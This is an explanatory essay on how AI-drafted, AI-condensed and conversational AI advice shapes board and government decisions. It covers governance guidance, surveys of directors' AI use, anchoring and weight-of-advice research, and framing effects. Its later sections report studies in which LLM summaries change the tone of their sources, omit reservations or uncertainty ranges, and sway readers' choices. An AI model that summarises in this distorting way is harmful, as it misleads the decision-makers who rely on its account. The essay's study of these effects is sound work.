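# How AI framing affects decision-makers' choices, and how options should be presented to them

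## What a decision package is and where AI enters it

A decision package is the set of papers that a person or board receives before making a decision, including any summary and recommendation. Company directors weighing an acquisition and ministers choosing between two rail routes both work from one. They seldom collect the facts themselves and instead rely on a preparer, who may be a finance team, a policy official, a consultant or, increasingly, an AI system. The AI systems relevant here are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can draft, shorten and answer questions about documents.

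The preparer has no vote but has a good deal of influence on the outcome. The preparer chooses the paper's anchors and frame, often without meaning to. An anchor is a figure or proposal that people see before they judge, and toward which their judgement then moves. A frame is the wording, order and emphasis in which the paper presents its facts. The preparer can also include or leave out alternatives, trade-offs and dissent. An alternative is a course of action that the decision-maker could actually take instead of the proposal. A trade-off is what the decision-maker must give up on one criterion to gain on another. Dissent is open disagreement with the proposal or the reasoning behind it.

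A director who changes her mind after reading a good paper has used it properly, so the fact that AI-written material changes people's minds does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. It is harder to tell when a change of mind is a mistake, which requires knowing what a decision package should contain and which parts of it came from the AI.

### What official guidance asks for

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the UK Corporate Governance Code, suggests good practice for the board papers of British listed companies. Under its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), last updated on 1 April 2026, papers should be accurate, clear, comprehensive and up to date. They should also contain a summary, state what the company expects of directors on the issue, and arrive well before the meeting. Companies may depart from these suggestions.

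The list has no entry for alternatives, risks or a recommendation, so a paper that puts forward a single proposal, with a neat summary and the words "for approval" at the top, could satisfy all of it. The FRC suggests further steps for significant decisions. The papers can describe how managers developed the proposal and who challenged it, so that directors who took no part in the project can judge the process before they judge the merits. The board can also commission an independent report, consult an expert or appoint a devil's advocate. Before a final decision, the chief executive should explain, in a balanced way, any divergence of view among senior managers. This is the closest the guidance comes to providing for dissent, but the chief executive could do it in two minutes at the meeting, and the paper itself need not mention any disagreement.

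The FRC also lists risk factors for poor decisions, including "poor quality papers" and management's habit of bringing matters to the board for sign-off rather than debate.

British civil servants follow much more detailed guidance. *The Green Book* (version of 5 February 2026) is the UK government's guidance on appraisal, which means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach a government objective. Departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending. Officials first set out why the government needs to act and what would happen if it did not. They then generate a longlist of varied options, cut it to a shortlist, analyse the shortlist in detail, and name one preferred option in their advice to the decision-maker.

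The detailed analysis is usually a social cost-benefit calculation. For each shortlisted option, officials estimate in pounds the costs and the benefits to UK society over the proposal's whole life. They remove general inflation from both and discount the later years, because people generally prefer to receive benefits sooner. They then subtract the costs from the benefits to get the option's net present social value. Officials must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful, by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefit. And they should work out switching values, so that the decision-maker knows which assumptions to worry about. For example, if a new depot is worth building only while traffic stays above 80% of the forecast, the switching value for traffic is 80% of the forecast.

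The UK government tells officials to weigh the risks, the cost to the public sector, who gains and who loses, and effects they cannot express in money, as well as these sums. It recommends presenting all of this for each option in an appraisal summary table. The shortlist always includes "business as usual", the outcome if current arrangements continue, even if it fails to meet the objectives. Officials compare the other options against this baseline.

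The two bodies guard against different failures. The FRC is concerned with proposals that nobody has tested, and says little about what a proposal should be compared with. The Green Book process requires a comparison, but the list of contents for its summary table has no entry for disagreement among the analysts. Together they give the usual parts of a full package: the question, the background, the options, their consequences, the risks, a recommendation and any dissent.

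The question deserves more scrutiny than it normally gets. Under the Green Book rules, no option except the baseline may go on the shortlist unless it achieves the objectives. If officials write the objective as "increase capacity at the existing site", they rule out every other site before the analysis starts, and the decision-maker may never learn that other sites could have been considered.

For its *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), Nasdaq surveyed 701 board members, executives and governance professionals in November and December 2025, and 78% saw room for improvement in their board materials. The most common request was an executive summary in each section (39%), followed by earlier distribution (37%), then more forward-looking and more concise material (36% each). All of these except earlier distribution are requests for someone to select and condense material, which an LLM can do in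 seconds.

### Drafting, condensing and advising

AI can draft the paper in a decision package, condense it for the reader, or advise the reader in conversation. These uses differ in which choices they leave to the AI and in who is in a position to notice those choices. Suppose a manufacturer's board must decide whether to close its older plant.

If an LLM drafts the paper, it can settle almost everything about how the decision is presented. The draft might be titled "Approval to close the northern plant" or "How should the company reduce surplus capacity?", and a board will discuss the two quite differently. The first savings figure on the page is the one most likely to anchor the debate. The list of options may omit leasing out half the site or running a single shift. Normally a human preparer reads the draft before it goes out, which is a real safeguard against wrong facts but probably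 a weaker one against gaps, because reviewers compare the statements on the page with what they know, and nothing on the page points to a missing option. Every director then receives the same question, figures and order, and none of them can tell which of these a person chose.

Condensing starts later, when the paper already exists with its question and options. A director who faces several hundred pages asks an LLM for a two-page summary, and the LLM's output determines which details are kept. The summary may reduce a savings range of £4 million to £9 million to "about £6.5 million", omit the finance director's reservation from deep in an appendix, or move redundancy costs from the first paragraph to the last. The director can check the summary against the original, but checking all of it would save no time. If several directors do this separately, they arrive at the meeting having in effect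 read different papers, and the preparer doesn't know what any of the summaries contained.

The format of a summary somewhat affects whether readers notice a missing risk. A table with a fixed row for risks, as in a Green Book appraisal, shows an empty cell, while two pages of fluent prose can omit a risk without a visible gap. A summary that management generates and prints at the front of the paper loses material, as any summary does, and also sets the frame for everybody at once.

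In conversation, the director chooses the question. She may ask what is wrong with the closure plan, or whether to vote for it. The AI's reply still determines which objection comes first, how certain it sounds, which figures appear and whether one option is presented as the answer. It can also bring in material from outside the package that no other director has seen. Because the exchange is private, if she uses a number from it in the boardroom, she will probably present it as her own, and colleagues will have no reason to ask for its source.

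Companies already use AI in this way, at least anecdotally. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, describes a chief executive who has an AI play the part of an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company who asks it to argue against every deal. Lloyds Banking Group reportedly uses an AI agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before high-level meetings. The head of capital markets at a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year told Birchall that a director they had known for years now asks questions that would never have come up before. A recruiter of directors, by contrast, saw a risk of a new kind of groupthink if whole boards rely on a tool that few of their members understand. Several of these sources sell software or services to boards. Their accounts show that the practice exists, but not whether it improves decisions.

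A few organisations let AI do more than advise. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a board seat and voting rights, though the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. On nearly all boards, AI still influences decisions through the board papers and the people who read them.

All three can happen to the same decision, and an omission at the drafting stage can then carry through the later ones. Suppose one LLM drafts the closure paper, another condenses it and a third discusses it with a director the night before the decision. If the draft never mentioned leasing the site, a summary of it can't restore that option. The option will come up in the director's discussion only if the director asks a broad enough question or the third LLM mentions it unprompted.

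### How many boards use it

Published figures for AI use by boards range from 8% to 92%, in surveys taken about half a year apart. Figures can also differ widely within one report. According to the Canadian law firm Fasken, 10% of respondents in a May 2026 Nasdaq report said they currently used AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no current plans. Fasken also quotes the report as noting that "by some accounts" about two-thirds of board members already use AI in their roles as directors.

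These numbers have different origins. Nasdaq contrasted the two-thirds with an 8% share of boards that had an approved AI tool. The 8% matches Nasdaq's own earlier *Pulse* survey, which also includes a 46% figure, for boards that were evaluating tools, so the two surveys are easy to confuse. The two-thirds comes from outside Nasdaq, and the sentence Fasken quotes doesn't name the source. The most likely source is work by Corporate Board Member, a magazine for directors, and Diligent, which sells software to boards. A Business Wire release about one of their surveys states that 66% of boards report using AI in the boardroom. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* gives 66% as the share of directors who were using generative AI in their board work in September 2025. Both figures are close to two-thirds, but that doesn't confirm that Nasdaq used either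 one.

Later surveys found higher figures. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reported 82% for June 2026, and OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, found 92% among the directors it surveyed.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, November–December 2025 | 701 directors, executives and governance professionals | The board uses organisation-approved AI tools | 8% |
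| Nasdaq, May 2026 report, via Fasken | Nasdaq's respondents | Current use of AI in connection with board work | 10% |
| Corporate Board Member and Diligent, September 2025 | Directors | Generative AI in their board work | 66% |
| The same, June 2026, via Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | Generative AI in their board work in the past six months | 82% |
| OnBoard, closed 1 June 2026 | Directors, within a sample of 531 | AI for board work | 92% |

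Most of the gap comes from how the two surveys worded their questions, and both figures could be true of the same boardroom. In the *Pulse* survey, Nasdaq asked "Does your board use AI tools for its board work?" and offered four answers: yes, with organisation-approved tools; not yet, but evaluating them; no, with no plans for the next twelve months; and unsure. None of these fits a director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot on her own account. Corporate Board Member and Diligent asked directors about their own use over six months, so a director who had tried AI once could say yes.

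Survey results on directors' AI use also depend on who answers. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April, went mainly to company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Of the respondents at public companies, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months. 47% of the public companies did not expressly support such use, and a director using a tool the company does not support has little reason to mention it to the company secretary. Respondents' lack of knowledge about directors cannot explain Nasdaq's 8%, though, because 73% of the people in that sample were board members.

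Some of the difference is due to growth. Corporate Board Member's figure rose by 16 points in nine months, and OnBoard's figure for directors rose from 69% to 92% between its 2025 and 2026 reports. The 82% figure comes from 104 respondents, so its sampling error would be about seven points either way even if the sample were random. It may well not have been, since directors who like AI are perhaps more willing to answer questions about it. Diligent, OnBoard and Nasdaq also all sell governance software. The first two benefit if people believe everyone already uses AI, while Nasdaq benefits if people believe boards lack an approved tool.

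Most directors at US listed companies probably now use an LLM for some part of their board work, but few of their boards seem to have given them one. The Federal Court of Australia, in its March 2026 judgment on the Star Entertainment directors, likewise treated common use among public company directors as a "contemporary reality". However, only 3% of boards in the survey behind the Business Wire release had fully integrated AI into risk oversight and strategic decisions.

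Separate figures for drafting, condensing and advising are much weaker. According to Fasken, the most common uses in Nasdaq's May report were drafting executive summaries (67%), summarising documents or background materials (65%) and developing presentations (45%). Those must be shares of some smaller group, since only a tenth of all respondents used AI. In the *Pulse* survey, Nasdaq asked only the 8% whose boards had approved tools about features, and 71% of them said their boards used AI to summarise information. Condensing is clearly common among those who use AI.

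Drafting is harder to count because most of it happens below the board, among staff these surveys rarely reach. Comments from Deloitte's respondents suggest that some of the "board use" they reported was management preparing the papers. Advice in conversation is even harder to count. Corporate Board Member's *AI in the boardroom* (2025) reports that 50% of respondents use AI for "meeting preparation", which could mean anything from checking a date to asking how to vote. Deloitte offered "preparing questions for management" as an answer, which is closer to advice, but a director can ask an AI for questions without asking for its view.

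By any of these counts, checking AI output is less common than using AI. Deloitte asked companies which policies they had for directors' use of AI, and 8% of public companies said they expected human review, source validation or accuracy checks of the output. So very few companies have a rule requiring anyone to check whether a summary has left out the finance director's reservation about the plant closure.

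## When moving toward an AI's figure is an error

Suppose a director expects closing a plant to cost £40 million, then reads an AI estimate of £60 million and settles on £50 million. Whether she made a mistake depends on how good each estimate was, which the size of her move doesn't show. Many psychologists would nonetheless call the move anchoring, and researchers who study AI advice often treat it as a bias.

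### Worthless numbers and useful ones

Anchoring got its bad reputation from experiments with uninformative numbers. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) describes the best-known one, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so the estimates differed by 36% of the gap between the anchors, when the anchors should have had no effect.

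In the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman call adjusting from an anchor and two other mental shortcuts "highly economical and usually effective", though prone to predictable errors. In Collins's example, someone pricing a four-bedroom house does well to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door.

AI advice is usually more like the neighbour's sale price than the wheel. Collins therefore argues that following it is not a bias, even when it makes the answer worse. He criticises two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, published in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022). By his account, online workers in the first experiment predicted whether students would pass a class, using advice from a simple statistical model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and picked 15 practice cases that supported this claim. On the test cases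 the model was 66.5% accurate, which the researchers cut to 58% by reversing eight of its predictions. Workers who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those who had less time, though the result was barely significant.

In the second experiment, the model was about 60% accurate. A group working without it did better than the assisted groups on the cases the model got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence that anchoring does harm. But the assisted groups did markedly better on the cases the model got right, and overall the groups performed about equally. Collins points out that the workers could have avoided all harm from the wrong predictions only by ignoring the model completely, which would have been strange given that they believed it was 85% accurate.

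This criticism of the experiments seems right. The workers reasonably relied on what the researchers had told them, but the accuracy figure was false, so relying on it still led to harm. Similarly, if a company buys an AI tool because of an inflated accuracy claim, its directors will follow the tool too far even though each of them behaves sensibly. The remedy is to give them an honest accuracy figure, since training them to resist anchors would do little good.

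Collins goes further and suggests that people usually move too little toward AI advice. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That shows people combine their own judgment with AI advice badly, but not whether they move toward the advice too little or too much. An expert who gives way to a poor AI and an amateur who overrules a good one would both produce this result.

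### The weight that advice deserves

To say "too little" or "too much", one needs a measure of how far somebody moved and a benchmark to compare it with. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The director's weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate.

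The benchmark takes a little algebra. Assume that neither the director nor the AI tends to err in one particular direction, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing hers is too high says nothing about the AI's. Call the standard deviation of her errors *s* and that of the AI's errors *a*. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical size of an error.) If she gives the AI a weight of *w*, the variance of her final error is

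(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*a*²

and this is smallest when

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

The table applies the formula to the plant, with typical errors of £10 million for the director.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Best final estimate | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | 0.8 | £56 million | £4.5 million | £5.6 million |
| £10 million | 0.5 | £50 million | £7.1 million | £7.1 million |
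| £20 million | 0.2 | £44 million | £8.9 million | £11.2 million |

Her move to £50 million, halfway to the AI's figure, is right only if her own estimate and the AI's are equally good. If the AI is accurate, the move is too small, and she would have done better to copy its figure. If the AI is poor, the move is too large, and she would have done better not to read its estimate.

Averages can hide these mistakes. If half the AI's estimates come from the accurate row of the table and half from the inaccurate one, the best weights average 0.5. A director who always moves halfway also averages 0.5, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss that she misjudged every case. People seem to behave somewhat like this. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a tendency to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not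 one has valuable information that it lacks. A director should move a long way toward the AI's estimate for a plant she has never visited, but barely at all if she has just heard from the regulator that the site needs an expensive clean-up and the AI doesn't know this.

The formula also assumes that the AI's figures are not consistently too high or too low. If they are off by an average of *b* in one direction and she doesn't know it, *a*² becomes *a*² + *b*². For example, if an otherwise accurate AI (*a* = 5) underestimates closure costs by £10 million on average, its figure should get a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.8. If she knows about the bias, she should correct the figure first and then give it the full 0.8, much as British officials adjust for optimism bias before they compare options.

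### When both estimates rest on the same data

Independent errors are the least realistic assumption for a board. The director and the AI have often read the same paper, and if the preparer got the redundancy terms wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Where *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

*w* = (*s*² − *rsa*) / (*s*² + *a*² − 2*rsa*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the accurate AI rises from 0.8 to 1, and the best weight on the inaccurate AI falls from 0.2 to 0. The director's estimate is then equivalent to the accurate AI's estimate with extra random error, so it adds no information and she should drop it. The inaccurate AI's figure is likewise equivalent to a noisier version of her own estimate, so she should give it no weight.

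If the director's and the AI's estimates are equally accurate, the best weight for each is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. Averaging two independent estimates with typical errors of £10 million reduces the typical error to £7.1 million. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to £8.7 million. A director whose estimate is close to the AI's will tend to feel surer than she should, because she is counting the same source twice.

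Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, include it in a model of a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation. In their model, the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Agarwal and colleagues found the same error in radiologists who were given AI predictions, according to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and also failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both.

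### A choice with no right answer

A closure cost eventually becomes known, but many of a board's choices, such as how much risk to take, never have a correct answer, so the formula can't be applied to them.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a choice of this kind in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*. They asked 400 employees in South Korea who bear the investment risk of their own workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could revise their first choice. A small bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both were leading OpenAI models when the experiment took place in spring 2024, but newer ones have long since replaced them. Half of each group also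 saw a short rationale for the portfolio.

About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios appeared in the employees' final choices (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). This share, called the pass-through, is almost identical to the 36% from the rigged wheel, where any influence was a mistake. In the pension experiment it could have been sensible, because anyone who gives advice some weight will move partway toward it.

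Of the 400 employees, 81% revised their portfolios, and those who did moved them about halfway to the AI's on average. Pass-through was 41% with a rationale and 32% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of giving a rationale.

The advice did change how much risk people took. Employees who saw the aggressive portfolio had an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher than the others, and volatility 2.1 points higher. Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe product, divided by the volatility. But the ratio is unreliable here because they calculated it as if the products' returns were uncorrelated. A modest correlation of 0.2 reverses which of the two recommended portfolios has the higher ratio.

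This experiment therefore cannot show whether the employees moved too far, but some may have moved too little. Of the employees, 27% believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had held such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the AI's advice, compared with 26% for everyone else. However, the employees gave these opinions after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choices.

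The two AI models worked from the same product table but gave widely different answers. Each model's own answers also varied. Choi and colleagues asked each one the identical question 100 times and used its most frequent answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. A director who asks once sees a single, confidently stated portfolio or closure cost and no sign of this variation. If she asks several times, or asks two systems, the variation gives her a rough minimum for the AI's typical error, because it doesn't reveal errors that all the answers share.

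### Good advice and bad advice

Where a true answer exists, researchers can check whether people follow an AI more when it is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working image-analysis system, highly accurate on about half the images and often far from the correct percentage on the others.

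Rosbach and colleagues then calculated how much the experts' final answers depended on their own first estimates (a coefficient of 0.55) and on the AI's predictions (0.44). The AI's coefficient was 0.74 in cases where its prediction turned out to be closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 where it turned out to be further away. Because the AI's prediction influenced experts even when it was the less accurate of the two, the researchers concluded that the experts were anchoring.

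Collins's objection also applies here. The experts could not know in advance which predictions were bad, so any sensible policy of using the AI would have let the bad ones influence them to some extent. They were right to rely on the AI less when it was worse, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 may overstate how well they did this. An expert who badly misjudges an image will usually come closer to the truth on a second look, with or without AI, and therefore closer to any prediction near the truth. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that estimated twice without help, so their study cannot separate this effect from the influence of the advice.

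Relying more on an AI under time pressure need not be an anchoring error and can be close to the right response. Time pressure raised the AI's coefficient from 0.41 to 0.48, but it also made the experts' unaided estimates worse, with the average error rising from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. As people's own errors grow, the best weight on advice grows too. If 0.41 was the best weight without time pressure, the formula for independent errors puts the best weight under time pressure at about 0.47. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the AI's errors were independent of the experts' and not consistently high or low.

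The average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under it. But a more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the decision often depends on which side of that threshold the estimate falls. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. They were right 29 times and wrong 38 times, though some might have changed their minds anyway. A board deciding whether a project clears a minimum return is in a similar position. An AI could make the board's forecasts more accurate on average and still turn a few correct votes into wrong ones.

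Telling people how accurate an AI is may not be enough for them to give its answers the right weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this on 377 US residents, who each viewed 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. After seeing an AI's answer, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", they could revise their estimate. Half of them knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. The other half knew nothing about its accuracy. The two groups revised their estimates in much the same way.

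Both groups underused the AI. Participants were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI alone was right in 76.3%. They left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, mostly when the AI agreed with them.

By Bayes' rule, participants also seem to have moved too little when they were unsure and too much when they were confident. The AI classified as "over 21" about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so this result should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. A participant at 45% should have moved to 69%, but participants near that level moved by about 8 points. Those who had put the chance at 10% or less moved from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI contradicted them, although the rule would take even someone at 10% only to about 23%. Many of the confident participants may have been too confident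 to begin with, in which case the large correction helped them.

The calculation also treats the AI's errors as independent of the participants', and Kovach and colleagues explain why no accuracy figure can fix that. The published rates covered all the photographs, but participants needed the AI's accuracy on photographs like the one they were judging, including those in which a teenager looks thirty to both people and machines. When people know nothing about how a source produces its answers, there is no single correct amount to move toward its answer. A director reading an LLM's view of an acquisition is normally in that position, because nobody has measured how often the system is right about acquisitions.

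### What a study has to measure

A study that reports only that people moved toward an AI's figure shows that the AI influenced them, but not that the influence was a bias. To show bias where a true answer exists, researchers need each person's estimate from before the advice, the final estimate and the true answer. From these they can work out how accurate the people and the AI were on the same cases and how far their errors overlapped, and therefore how much weight people should have given the AI's figure. They also need a group that reconsiders without advice, or they will count ordinary second thoughts as the AI's influence. Neither the pension experiment nor the pathology study had such a group.

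The choice of measure affects whether a move away from the AI's figure can be detected. Alongside their coefficients, Rosbach and colleagues report an average of 0.51 on an adjusted weight of advice, which always falls between 0 and 1 and ignores the direction of movement. A director who starts at £40 million, sees the AI's figure of £60 million and drops to £30 million has an ordinary weight of −0.5, which shows that she moved away. On the adjusted measure she scores 0.25, as if she had partly followed the AI.

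Researchers should also count separately how often people accept wrong AI suggestions and how often they change right ones, because a remedy for one mistake can make the other worse. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, as Collins reads the results, whatever made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong also made them less likely to follow it when it was right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recorded both mistakes. They asked 2,784 participants to check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports, a task close to what a conscientious reader of a board paper does. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. That looks more like avoiding work than anchoring, and measuring only movement toward the AI's figure could not have distinguished the two.

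Whether moving toward an AI's figure is an error also depends on what people knew. If researchers overstate an AI's accuracy, participants who rely on it heavily are responding reasonably to what they were told. The clearest evidence of bias would come from people who follow a figure they know to be irrelevant, like the number on the wheel, or who give an AI the same weight after learning that it does badly on the kind of case they are judging. For choices with no right answer, such as the pension portfolios, researchers could compare the final choice with the goals people stated beforehand. An employee who says she can't afford large losses and then chooses the aggressive portfolio has probably made an error, regardless of the portfolio's Sharpe ratio.

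None of these experiments involved a board. Participants worked alone, mostly on questions that take seconds, and nobody could challenge their reasoning before their answers were final. Discussion might correct a director who gives the AI's figure too much or too little weight, or it might spread the error if several directors have seen the same figure. Boards also learn slowly and selectively, because they find out what a closure cost only years later and never find out what a rejected closure would have cost. For forecasts that can eventually be checked, a company could record the directors' first estimates, the AI's figure, the number the board used and the actual result. After a few dozen such forecasts, it would have at least a rough idea of how much weight to give its AI.

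## Framing and omission in AI-written summaries

A decision-maker can make a detectable mistake even when a choice has no right answer. If she would approve a plan after reading one description but reject it after reading another description of the same facts, at least one of those decisions doesn't follow from what she wants. Psychologists call this kind of reversal a framing effect.

If closing the northern plant would cut 600 of the manufacturer's 2,000 jobs, a summary could say "the plan keeps 1,400 of 2,000 jobs" or "the plan cuts 600 of 2,000 jobs." This is equivalence framing, which means describing the same facts in different words. A reader can work out either sentence from the other.

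Emphasis framing means selecting, ordering or stressing some true facts over others, as when a summary of the closure plan moves the redundancy costs to the last line. Omission goes further, because even a careful reader can't recover the missing fact from the summary. For example, the summary might leave out that the plant's largest customer may cancel its contract when production moves.

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only if the missing fact could have changed the decision. Whether a fact counts as omitted also depends on what else the director reads. If the finance director's reservation appears in an appendix but not in the summary, it is less prominent for a director who reads both but omitted for one who reads only the summary.

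### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard example of equivalence framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. They described the same outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
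|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The certain programme has the same result in both rows, and the gamble also saves 200 people on average. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the gap of 50 percentage points between similar groups implies that many people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

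Later researchers have mostly replicated the framing effect, though it was often smaller. In the Many Labs project (2014), teams repeated the original problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) also cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, who found a reliable effect whose size depended on the task's design.

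### When the wording is itself information

Descriptions that look equivalent often aren't quite. "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400. Some readers may take it to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. For them, the certain programme really is better in the first version. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", but other researchers later found it with similarly explicit wording.

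A writer's choice of words can also reveal what the writer knows. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, found that people are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before, and that listeners who hear "half full" infer that it was. A finance director who writes "a 30% chance of missing the target" instead of "a 70% chance of meeting it" may have expected better odds, so a colleague who knows her and becomes more cautious is responding to evidence.

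That inference is much weaker when an LLM chose the words, because the choice may come from the prompt or from patterns in the training text rather than from knowledge of the plant. The same response can therefore be sensible when a person chose the words and a mistake when an LLM did, and the director often can't tell which it was.

### How often summaries change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues at UC San Diego (2025) measured how often LLM summaries change the tone of the original. They had six models summarise Amazon product reviews and broadcast news interviews. Another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the models, 26.42% of summaries had a different label from the original.

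They also checked whether summaries favoured early text. They split each original into three equal parts and scored how close in meaning each part was to the summary. They counted a summary as favouring early text if the first part scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle part. This was true of 10.12% of summaries.

Both measures are rough. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that the 0.05 threshold was a simple rule of thumb. The count also leaves out the last third of the text. They assumed that every part of an interview deserves equal coverage, but the paper's editor objected that summarising would be pointless if that were true, which seems right. Writers also tend to put their main point first, so a good summary will often resemble the opening.

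GPT-4o-mini's tone labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings in 92% of 500 test cases. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs with no real change in tone would appear to change. Its mistakes on a text and its summary probably coincide quite often, which would reduce the number of false alarms, but the 26.42% must include some.

The models are also old or small by the standards of 2026. They include GPT-3.5-turbo and several open models that can run on a single computer. Within this study, though, the newer models did worse. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only four models and reported 21.86%. The whole rise to 26.42% comes from two newer models added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, each of which changed the label of more than 40% of the interviews.

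For boards, the bigger problem is that tone is the wrong thing to measure. A product review usually has an overall tone that a summary must keep, but a board paper is mostly neutral. If an LLM dropped the finance director's reservation or the range around the savings figure, the summary would still be neutral, so this method would record no change.

### Whether altered summaries change choices

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone matters, using cases in which an LLM had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms, although both the university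 and the paper's abstract describe it as "32% more likely". Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The 52% figure is surprisingly high for readers of neutral and negative reviews. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two makers of the same product, which would explain the figure, since it is close to the 50% expected by chance.

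The researchers chose extreme cases, so the test shows the effect a badly distorted summary can have, but very little about the effect of a typical one. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 4% of review summaries shifted from neutral or negative to positive. The most common shift was from positive to neutral.

The shoppers reasonably believed a summary that misreported its source, much as the workers in Rastogi's experiments believed a false accuracy figure. Directors are better protected in some ways, because they have the original paper, can question managers, and may have colleagues who read the passage that the summary distorted. But a summary of a board pack can leave out far more than a summary of a product review.

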